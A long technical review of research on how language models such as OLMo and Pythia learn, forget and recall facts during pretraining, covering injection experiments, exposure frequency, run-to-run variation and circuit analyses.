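A rough calculation shows how much the interval could matter. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain $J$, and each gain fades along the fitted line regardless of the others. If the fact appears every $T$ tokens and the zero point is $\tau$, the gain that remains just before the next exposure settles at

$$J \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor \tau/T \rfloor} a \log_{10}\frac{\tau}{kT}$$

With $a = 0.25$ and $\tau$ = 105 billion, a fact that appears every billion tokens would keep a gain of about $11J$, and one that appears every 10 billion tokens would keep $0.9J$. A fact that appears every 100 billion tokens would keep almost nothing. On these assumptions, the log probability levels off at a value that depends on how often the fact appears. Real training won't follow this pattern exactly, partly because the learning rate usually falls over the run.

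Rapid early forgetting also makes published checkpoints harder to compare. According to the fitted line, a checkpoint saved 500 steps after an exposure retains only about 43% of the peak gain. Two neighbouring checkpoints can therefore give "Ottawa" different probabilities just because one was saved sooner after a text about Canada.

### Repetition, paraphrase and batch size

Identical repetitions produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster. At the 170-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.26 after identical repetitions and 0.20 after paraphrases. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the remaining gains were similar. The team suggests that this helps explain why developers get better models when they remove duplicate documents.

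A 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger benefit from paraphrasing, which raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to batch size, which was 96 sequences in that study and 2,048 in the injection study. In their own tests with batches of 64, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model began to get worse after about 20 exposures to the same documents, but with paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. With batches of 256, identical repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on questions that required inference. Larger batches contain more ordinary text, which seems to prevent the same overfitting that paraphrasing prevents.

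Lee and colleagues also resumed training OLMo 2 7B with its original data and training state, at a batch size of 1,024, and again found no consistent advantage for paraphrases. But they injected text at every one of 100 steps, which left the model no time to forget between exposures. Their experiments therefore explain the overfitting better than they explain the slower forgetting after paraphrases.

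Batch size affects forgetting too. In the injection experiments, cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the jumps larger but generally raised the decay constants, to between 0.24 and 0.32. For exact sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the estimated zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Most of that drop occurred because each step contained one-sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 10,750, a factor of only 2.3.

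The difference in tokens still matters in practice. A fact's frequency in the corpus determines how many tokens pass before the model sees it again, and with small batches the model makes many more updates in that time. The small-batch runs also started without the training algorithm's saved state, so batch size may not explain the whole effect.

### Forgetting over longer stretches of training

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed real documents for much longer. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Ai2's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as a control. They measured how much more probable each inserted document became than its partner. This reflects memory of a text,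 which is broader than recall of any one fact in it.

The controls were essential because inserting many scientific papers raised the log probability even of scientific papers that were in neither run's training data, by 0.042 per token in the new run. The extra effect of inserting a particular paper was only 0.023. For papers inserted up to 32 times, this extra effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, which supports the idea that small gains add up.

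Banaei and colleagues would have found no sign of forgetting from the final model alone, because documents inserted early and late in the stage had left traces of about the same size. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps showed that this was a coincidence. Early documents produced larger jumps because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage, but they also had more training after them. For documents inserted before step 4,000, the average peak was 0.084 and 21% of it survived, leaving about 0.018. For those inserted after step 20,000, the average peak was 0.022 and 82% survived, which also left about 0.018.

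Across all these documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures understate the loss because the first checkpoint came, on average, about 500 steps after an insertion and so missed the true peak. The line fitted to OLMo 7B, with its value at 500 steps taken as the peak, predicts about 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of these ranges. The close match must be partly luck, because the model, batch size and learning rate were different, but it suggests that forgetting keeps slowing in roughly the same way well beyond 1,500 steps.

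However, forgetting may track the total learning rate after an exposure better than it tracks the number of steps. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that finds web pages by generating their identifiers. How much it forgot depended on the sum of the learning rates over all steps after an item's last exposure. The model retained items followed by 5,900 steps at very low learning rates as well as it retained items seen later. Its training didn't use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the forgetting must have come from the updates made for other data. A similar effect appears in OLMo. With identical repetitions, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot more slowly at its latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was less than half its earlier value, but this difference disappeared when the injection team used the same rate at every checkpoint.

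Early exposures can also leave almost no measurable trace in a finished model. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted texts such as synthetic biographies and trivia questions during only one part of training. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. A model that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw the same texts throughout. *Hubble* also found that models memorised the texts less when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, as the idea of a critical interval would predict.

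These experiments inserted facts on purpose. *LMEnt* (2025) examines facts that occurred naturally in a 1-billion-parameter model's training data, testing the model every 20,000 steps with questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The model kept learning some facts and losing others throughout training. The paper counts a fact as known if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of these changes may reflect lucky or unlucky answers.

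### Can a model lose recall without losing the fact?

A model may fail a recall test on a fact while information about it remains in the weights. Davidson and colleagues found that models could still recognise answers they no longer produced. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote facts into a model in twenty successive updates. For facts that failed every strict question at the end, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained. Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact written later. Newer facts seem to have interfered with answers that the model still partly remembered.

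*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) provides stronger evidence. When researchers fine-tuned a model on new facts alone, its recall of old facts collapsed but later returned, though the model never saw the old facts again, so the information must have survived the collapse. With a different choice of new facts, the same procedure caused slow and lasting forgetting. Both experiments took place after pretraining, so they don't show how often hidden facts occur during pretraining. But they mean that a drop in recall between two checkpoints is weak evidence that the weights have lost the fact.

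### Do later checkpoints learn new facts more easily?

In the injection study, training on more text did not help a model learn a new fact from fewer exposures. The jump after an exposure was about the same size at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. This was also true in an additional test with the same learning rate at all three checkpoints, so a falling learning rate had not hidden an improvement. The researchers concluded that longer training helps because it exposes the model to more facts, more often.

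A second team found that later checkpoints do worse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, start from the view that a feed-forward layer works like a memory. Its output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a row of the layer's second weight matrix, and the coefficient $c_i(x)$ says how strongly the input activates it. They averaged the size of each coefficient over many tokens, divided by the total so that the values in a layer sum to one, and called the results $p_i$. *Knowledge entropy* is the entropy of these values, added up over all layers:

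$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is high when the model uses many vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few. In OLMo it fell throughout pretraining. This could affect learning because the gradient, which determines how training changes each vector, is proportional to its coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = c_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \mathrm{FFN}(x)}$$

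Here $L$ is the training loss. If a few vectors have most of the activity, they also receive most of the changes, so new facts may overwrite each other and older facts.

To test this, Kim and colleagues trained OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with invented passages adapted from the injection study, and measured the final improvement in the log probability of the probes. At their main learning rate of 0.0004, the improvement for the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 25.2% for the checkpoint at step 118,000 to 18.8% for the final checkpoint, while the drop in performance on six general benchmarks grew from 10.5% to 19.5%. The result depends heavily on the learning rate.

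| Learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.0004 | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |

The decline almost disappears at the lowest learning rate. The checkpoint at step 118,000 had already been training at close to 0.0004, but by about step 360,000 the rate had fallen to 0.00023 and was still falling. Using 0.0004 for every checkpoint therefore raised the rate sharply for the late ones. Part of the decline may reflect how poorly late checkpoints handle suddenly larger updates.

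Kim and colleagues also tried to restore the final model's ability to learn by scaling up the weights behind the less active half of its coefficients. The model then learned more and forgot less, and weakening those coefficients had the opposite effect. These results are better evidence that entropy affects learning than the strong correlation between the two, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. But the altered model did worse than an unaltered mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same treatment made earlier checkpoints perform worse, so low entropy can't be the whole explanation.

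Shorter runs may also end before the decline begins. In OLMo 1B, the ability to learn improved at first and fell only after what Kim and colleagues take to be a stable point, at about step 118,000 or 495 billion tokens. Pythia's training ends at 300 billion tokens, and the Pythia model they tested was still improving at that point. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares six models from several families and reports that those with more training tokens per parameter generally gained less from text about recent events, with a rank correlation of −0.63. This is only modest support for a late decline, because the models are few and differ in many ways.

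Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest the opposite. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models learn about new people in synthetic biographies more easily as training progresses. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found that models memorise new random sequences after fewer presentations if they have already been trained on others.

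These results are compatible if learning ability rises early and later levels off or declines. A model trained from scratch first has to develop general ways of processing its input, which help it learn every later item. OLMo had probably developed most of them by 170 billion tokens, the earliest point in the injection study. The experiments also measured different things, since the injection team looked at the jump just after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues looked at what was left after further training on unfamiliar text at a fixed learning rate. When they showed the final OLMo checkpoint a passage only once, the log probability of the passage's probes ended lower than it had started. That result alone doesn't show whether the model barely learned the passage or learned it and then forgot it.

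## Which facts are learned first?

In injection experiments, researchers decide how often a fact appears, but in ordinary pretraining one capital city may appear in thousands of documents and another in only a few. A reasonable guess is that models learn the more common facts first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using OLMo-7B and 1,197 facts, each translated into 12 languages. The facts cover 12 relations, and more than a third concern capitals or continents.

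They tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, which is about 1.7 trillion tokens into training. The prompts were questions such as "Where is France's capital located?", and an answer counted as correct if the generated text contained the right name. Checking only the first token would have been unreliable, because "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" start with the same token.

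English recall reached about 80% by step 50,000 (209 billion tokens) and hardly rose after that. The model therefore acquired most of these well-known facts in the first eighth of the training studied. Spanish, French and Catalan kept improving for longer. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off at much lower accuracy, typically before step 2,000.

### How well frequency predicts recall

The team estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents in OLMo's training corpus that contain both its subject and its object. At steps 5,000 and 10,000, frequency was only weakly related to recall. By step 30,000, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.95. At step 400,000 it was 0.93.

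These correlations describe groups of facts with similar frequencies. At any one checkpoint the model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall can only be calculated over a group, and averaging hides most of the exceptions. The correlations also pool all 12 languages. English facts are the most frequent in the corpus and the best recalled, so part of the correlation reflects differences between languages. The trend still appears within each language. In Russian, for example, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

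Liu and colleagues also tried to predict from frequency which individual facts would be recalled at step 400,000. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts. It classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly, which they describe as strong prediction for many languages. But ignoring frequency and always guessing the more common outcome for that language is almost as accurate. The table shows this for the version of their test that excludes facts written identically in two or more of the languages.

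| Language | Facts | Threshold (documents) | Correct using the threshold | Correct ignoring frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 108 | 751 | 747 |
| Spanish | 933 | 5 | 546 | 497 |
| French | 943 | 19 | 588 | 570 |
| Russian | 1,084 | 201 | 761 | 748 |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 3,485 | 988 | 987 |

The threshold identified only one of the 210 facts the model recalled in Arabic. It gained more than two percentage points in only one of the 12 languages, Spanish. A single cut-off is a crude way to use frequency, and nearly all the English facts were common enough to learn, so it could explain little there. Even so, a document count is a poor predictor of when a model will acquire a particular fact.

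Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, so a correlation between frequency and early learning can't show that frequency is the cause. When Chan and colleagues selected training text that mentioned countries more evenly, their small models learned to compare countries correctly sooner. However, selecting different text may also have changed the topics in the training data.

### Rare facts that the model recalls anyway

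In every language except English, the model recalled more than 100 facts that fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer, in which the model learns a fact from English text and can then use it in another language. The threshold for "rare" can be high (3,485 documents in Arabic), but most facts in the languages with non-Latin scripts appeared very few times or never.

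Their most direct evidence comes from comparing the model's hidden states for each question with those for its English translation. After about 50,000 steps, these hidden states were more alike for rare facts that the model recalled than for rare facts that it didn't. Shared spelling explains few of these cases, since only 6 of the 169 in Spanish and none of the 209 in Arabic had an answer spelled as in English. Similar hidden states weren't enough for recall, though, because the hidden states for unrecalled facts also moved closer to those for their English versions without the model learning to answer the questions.

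Some of these answers may be guesses, because they were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. The researchers suggest that names of this kind transfer easily, but Arabic accuracy levelled off suspiciously early, before step 2,000, when the model had processed only about 8 billion tokens and its recall didn't yet depend much on frequency. Removing the English text about a fact from the training data would be a better test. If the model then failed in Arabic as well, transfer would be the likely explanation.

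If transfer explains many of these cases, exposures to a fact in English count towards recalling it in Arabic. A fact could then pass the learnability threshold in a language where it almost never appears.

### What counts as an exposure?

Counting how often texts state a fact is difficult within a single language too. A count of documents that contain both "Canada" and "Ottawa" would include a report on an ice hockey match that mentions both without saying that one is the capital of the other. It would miss a text that states the fact using only "the country" and "its capital".

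In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted exposures up to each checkpoint by searching OLMo's reconstructed training batches for about 10,000 names. Searching 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. They counted two names as appearing together only if both were in the same training sequence, because long documents are split during training and the model may never process the parts together. By the final checkpoint, these counts were close to counts based on whole documents, which were slightly too high. Document counts are therefore good enough for ranking facts by frequency, but only batch counts show when the exposures happened.

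Including alternative names can catch mentions that a search for one name would miss. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 2,000 people, places and other entities across the whole Olmo 3 corpus, without counting overlapping names twice. But short names are often ambiguous. "Buffalo" may mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a text search can't distinguish between them.

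*LMEnt*, a suite of models and data, was built to solve this problem. It contains 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on English Wikipedia, and labels for the entities mentioned in every passage. The labels come from Wikipedia's links, a program that matches names to entities, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Researchers can use each label to find the training step at which a model read the passage. The suite has a checkpoint about every 33 million tokens, some sixty times as often as Pythia usually does.

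When its creators compared this method with text searches on 1,000 entities, it found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search. At least 97% of the passages it returned were about the right entity, compared with 27% for a text search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names. Adding alternative names made the text searches worse overall, because the wrong matches outweighed the extra correct ones. A language model judged the matches and had trouble with passages that never named the entity, so the test provides little evidence about how well the labels handle pronouns.

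With these better counts, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than the count for either name alone or the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. But frequency still left much of the variation in recall unexplained. Between two tests, the largest model began to recall 8% of the facts that came up only 1 to 10 times and stopped recalling 5.2% of those that came up more than 1,000 times. The losses among frequent facts may be partly because the model had already learned more of them and so had more to forget.

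Wording may also matter. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model did better when more of the passages explicitly named both entities. The wording was not varied deliberately, so the passages may have differed in other ways. The type of relation also makes a difference, with the largest gains coming between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion and between 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries. But *LMEnt* models were trained only on Wikipedia, repeated up to six times, and web text probably contains more varied and less explicit wording.

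### Knowledge that varies from year to year

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, avoid searching for wordings altogether. They used eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If some knowledge is equally common every year, all eight should find it about equally probable, however the pages word it. For 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, the researchers measured the average surprisal per token of each question together with its correct answer. Their temporal variability score is

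$$\mathrm{TVS} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of surprisal across the eight models}}{\text{mean surprisal across the eight models}}$$

They divided questions of similar length into thirds by this score and tracked the accuracy of six other models, including two from Pythia and two from OLMo. They rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, the most variable third was 0.8 points behind the most stable third, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end of training, the most variable third was 7.3 points ahead on average and led in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

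The two groups' similar scores at the first checkpoints are not very informative. Those checkpoints came after 0.54 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 billion for OLMo. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that small Pythia models begin to give non-random answers only at around 2 billion tokens, so any two groups of questions would score about the same before then.

Much of the final gap comes from question difficulty. The score divides the standard deviation of a question's surprisal across the years by its mean, so easier questions can count as more variable. If two questions both have a standard deviation of 0.1 but their mean surprisals are 2.0 and 2.5, their scores are 0.05 and 0.04. When Su and colleagues removed the part of the score that mean surprisal could predict, the gap fell to 3.7 points. It fell to 1.4 when they also controlled for how often and how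 strongly the yearly models preferred the right answer. Using the standard deviation alone reversed the result, because harder questions vary more in absolute terms.

The effect held up best on MMLU and the two parts of ARC, which test scientific and academic knowledge. The gap on these was still 6.9 points after the first control, compared with 0.5 on the other three benchmarks. This suggests that some knowledge improves later for reasons other than average difficulty, though the score measures variation between years rather than how common the knowledge is.

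These benchmark questions also don't each test a single fact. "A meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it" nearly does, but "How do you take soap off of clean dishes?" depends on general experience. A model can also improve on either question by getting better at rejecting wrong options. Each model's results come from one training run, so it is unclear how much the pattern would change if the same model were trained again.

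### How much depends on the run?

To study this kind of variation, van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. The runs differ in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text. Average accuracy followed nearly the same curve in every run except two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with worse scores.

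Individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. At step 10,000, a run agreed with its own final answers only about as well as it agreed with another run.

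Models this small often guess, so some of the disagreement must come from guesses rather than from facts that one run had learned and another hadn't. The study also didn't measure when individual facts were learned. The closest evidence on timing comes from Chang and colleagues, whose five runs also differed in starting weights and data order. The ages at which the models learned individual tokens had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, and token frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in the average age.

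Much of this apparently data-driven order comes from common words being learned before rare ones. A rough calculation can remove this effect. If learning dates vary equally in every run, a correlation of 0.84 means that 84% of the variation is shared between runs and 16% is specific to each run. Frequency accounts for about 66 of the 84 shared points, leaving about 18. Among tokens of equal frequency, the correlation between two runs would then be only 18 / (18 + 16), or about 0.5.

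Predictions of rare words seem to vary most between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five of the Pythia runs at each size by the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. For frequent tokens, the runs became more alike during training. For infrequent ones, they ended up less alike than before training, when they all gave every token about the same probability. The answers to factual questions are often rare names, so the point at which a model learns them may vary more between runs than it does for ordinary words.

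Results from comparing different models are similarly mixed. In the study of 91 tasks by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the order in which abilities appeared had a rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in models' word predictions. But *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models trained on identical data memorised entirely different passages. Learning a fact probably falls between learning a general ability and memorising a passage word for word, so these results don't establish how consistent the order in which models learn facts would be.

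Researchers could measure this with existing checkpoints. Pythia also has 160-million-parameter runs in which only the starting weights or only the data order changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which subject areas contributed most and least to training, and found that the areas shifted at similar stages when only the starting weights differed. Dating individual facts in the same runs would show whether some facts are learned late because of when they appear in the training data. However, models this small would limit the test to very common facts, whose dates probably vary least.

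## What changes inside the model as recall improves?

Almost all the evidence so far has come from the models' answers, but finding where a fact is stored also requires following the model's internals as those answers improve. Hakimi and colleagues did this for factual recall in OLMo-7B, at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens and at the end of training, after 2.73 trillion.

Their test set has 160 facts from ten relations. Seven relations, with 113 facts, make up a group they call location-based. It covers capitals, company headquarters and landmarks, as well as official languages and athletes' sports, which fit the label more loosely. The other 47 facts have a person's name as the answer, either the author of a book, the director of a film or the head of a company. Top-1 accuracy reached 80% on the location-based facts at the fifth checkpoint, after about 105 billion tokens,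 but not until the fourteenth on names, after about 293 billion.

The right name was often among the model's ten most probable tokens before it ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer than locations because the training text contains more well-known people than well-known places, so the model has more candidates to rank. A simpler reason may be that the words in the name group are rarer. By the researchers' own counts, the subjects and answers in that group appear about 2,000 times each on average in a large text corpus, compared with about 92,000 times for those in the location group.

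Both curves cover only facts for which the finished model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 75%. They therefore have to end near 100%, and they leave out any fact that OLMo learned and then permanently forgot.

### Tracing the route to an answer

Hakimi and colleagues traced active components backwards from the output using a method called information flow routes. The method starts from the hidden state that the model uses to predict a token and scores how much each attention head and feed-forward layer contributed to it. It keeps the contributions above a threshold, moves back to the states they came from, and repeats the scoring until it reaches the input. This gives a graph of components for every token in the sentence.

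Unlike causal tracing, the method doesn't compare the prompt with a corrupted version. It can't isolate the effect of the subject, so a route for "Ottawa" also includes components that handle grammar or place names in general.

The next step was to sort components by how widely the model used them. At a given checkpoint, let $c_{ft}$ be 1 if a component is on the route for token $t$ in the sentence about fact $f$, and 0 if it isn't. The component's score on a set of tokens $T(f)$ is

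$$c_f(T) = \frac{1}{|T(f)|} \sum_{t \in T(f)} c_{ft}$$

Different choices of tokens define four roles:

- *General*: all the tokens in the sentence, averaged over all facts.
- *Entity*: only the tokens of the subject and the answer, averaged over all facts.
- *Relation-answer*: only the tokens of the answer, averaged over the facts in one relation.
- *Answer-specific*: only the tokens of the answer to one fact.

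An attention head has a role if its score for that role is above 0.1. If it qualifies for several roles, it gets only the broadest one. A head with no role counts as deactivated.

The answer-specific label identifies heads that the model rarely uses for these sentences. It doesn't depend on what the heads do when the model uses them, so an answer-specific head need not hold a single fact. For example, in a relation with 17 facts whose answers are single tokens, a head on the route to just one of those answers has a relation score of 1/17, or 0.06. That is too low for the relation-answer role, so the head may count as answer-specific. If it joins the route to a second answer, its score rises to 0.12 and its label changes.

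OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The number with a role almost quadrupled during training.

| Role | Heads at the first checkpoint | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 113 | 423 |

General heads made up 83% of the active heads at first and 55% at the end. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general-purpose heads and later adds specialised ones. Many heads switched from deactivated to answer-specific and back. Heads in the first ten layers and the last dozen or so changed roles often, while those in between were fairly stable.

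The number of active heads kept growing long after the model could answer most of the questions, so much of that growth can't be necessary for recall. Part of it may come from the fixed threshold, because more heads will pass it if the model spreads the same work more evenly across them. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other values of the threshold for roles.

### Why the feed-forward layers look stable

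The feed-forward layers changed much less. All 32 contributed to the answers at every stage, so the researchers raised the threshold for assigning a role from 0.1 to 0.9. Most layers still counted as general at the higher threshold, but many of them switched to the relation-answer role around the seventh and eighth checkpoints, when accuracy passed 80%.

This switch is the study's clearest case of co-emergence, but it may have a trivial explanation. A layer changes from general to relation-answer when it falls below 90% on the tokens of whole sentences but stays above 90% on the answers for some relation. That could happen even if the layer's role in producing answers stayed the same and its role in producing words such as "the" shrank slightly.

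A larger problem is that the study counts each feed-forward layer as one unit, although it contains thousands of neurons. A layer could come to store every capital city in the test set during training without its label changing. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that grouping so many neurons makes a layer likely to appear general, and they didn't have the computing power to examine neurons separately. On the standard account, feed-forward layers supply most of the information about a subject, so examining them less precisely than other components limits what the study can show about where facts are stored.

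The researchers also did not ablate (remove) any of the model's components, so their results show which components are active, but not which are necessary. They consider this an advantage because other parts of a network can compensate for an ablation.

### How much turnover is an overlap of 0.2?

To measure how far a set of components changed, Hakimi and colleagues used the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

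$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is 1 when two sets of heads are identical and 0 when they have none in common. For answer-specific heads, the last of the 40 checkpoints and the finished model had an overlap of 0.2. The paper presents this as evidence of rapid turnover, since that checkpoint came "just before the final model".

Those two points are about 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than twice the training the model had received by the fortieth checkpoint, so the overlap is very weak evidence of how fast the heads changed. If both sets had 99 heads, an overlap of 0.2 would mean that they shared 33, while two random sets of that size would share about ten. A good many heads therefore kept this narrow role, or returned to it, over this long stretch of training.

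Low overlap can also arise when the model hasn't changed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five finished models on six tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one task. They scored the components with two standard methods, and for the same task in the same model, the two circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. Hakimi and colleagues used one method throughout, so a change of method doesn't explain their figure. But the comparison shows how much the circuit researchers find depends on their scoring method.

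Li and Subramani then tested whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits. With the second method, this difference was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components seem to be feed-forward layers that the model uses for almost everything. If the same is true of OLMo's routes for facts, many of the components on those routes are not specific to facts.

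Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but they varied from one question to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half the examples of a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Separate neurons for each fact would produce this pattern, but so would noise in the scores. The tasks also included arithmetic and logic, where the first explanation does not apply.

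### The same algorithm with different heads

A model can also replace the heads in a circuit without changing how it solves the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found this in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). None of their four tasks was factual recall. In the one they studied most closely, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other three, it should choose a pronoun that matches a name, a verb that matches its subject, or a year later than a given one.

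At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much the model's output would change if each connection carried information from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit for the John and Mary task works in three steps:

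1. Some heads detect that John's name has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from John.
3. A last group copies Mary's name to the end of the prompt or lowers the probability of the repeated name.

To find out whether the model worked this way throughout training, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with that from ablating everything that could affect the same point in the circuit:

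$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads for this step}}{\text{effect of ablating all components that could affect it}}$$

Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed high, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same was true of the larger models, apart from small differences in which types of head took part.

Yet individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took over. Performance on the tasks stayed steady. The researchers suspect that the network compensates automatically when a head changes, but they didn't test how.

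This evidence is stronger than a comparison of routes because it comes from ablation, although the persistence of the algorithm was tested on only one task. Other studies of recall from the prompt are consistent with it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion active parameters. The initial heads in the circuit overlapped with the final ones by only about a third. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that the top-ranked heads changed while such a circuit was forming, but the set of roles they filled did not.

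The turnover in OLMo's factual routes is therefore not specific to facts. It is harder to infer from these tasks whether the algorithm for recalling facts also persists. A head can copy "Mary" from the prompt without storing any information about Mary, so another head can easily replace it. Geva and colleagues found that some heads encode links between particular subjects and their attributes, and a head that replaced one of these would have to learn the links too.

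### Circuits in continued pretraining

Several teams have traced circuits for recalling facts while continuing to train pretrained models on new text. They control which facts the models see in this text and can save a checkpoint after every pass through the data (an epoch). This training is much shorter and more repetitive than pretraining, and the models already have circuits for recalling other facts when it begins.

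In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, city, university, subject studied and employer. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the connections that mattered most for recalling these attributes, keeping enough of them to preserve over 70% of the model's performance. They used entropy to measure how evenly importance was spread across the connections, much as Kim and colleagues did for the vectors in feed-forward layers. Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as importance became concentrated in a few connections. The shift from the fast decline to the slow one came after seven epochs in GPT-2 Small and after one in the two largest models. Ou and colleagues call the period before this shift formation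 and the period after it optimisation.

During the formation phase, attention heads that move information to the end of the prompt appeared in the middle and upper layers of the GPT-2 models. During the optimisation phase, the circuit's structure stayed nearly the same, but recall kept improving. The researchers infer that the lower layers were then building richer representations of the people. This order is relevant to whether retrieval circuits form before facts, but the evidence for the change in the lower layers is indirect because the researchers didn't intervene on those layers.

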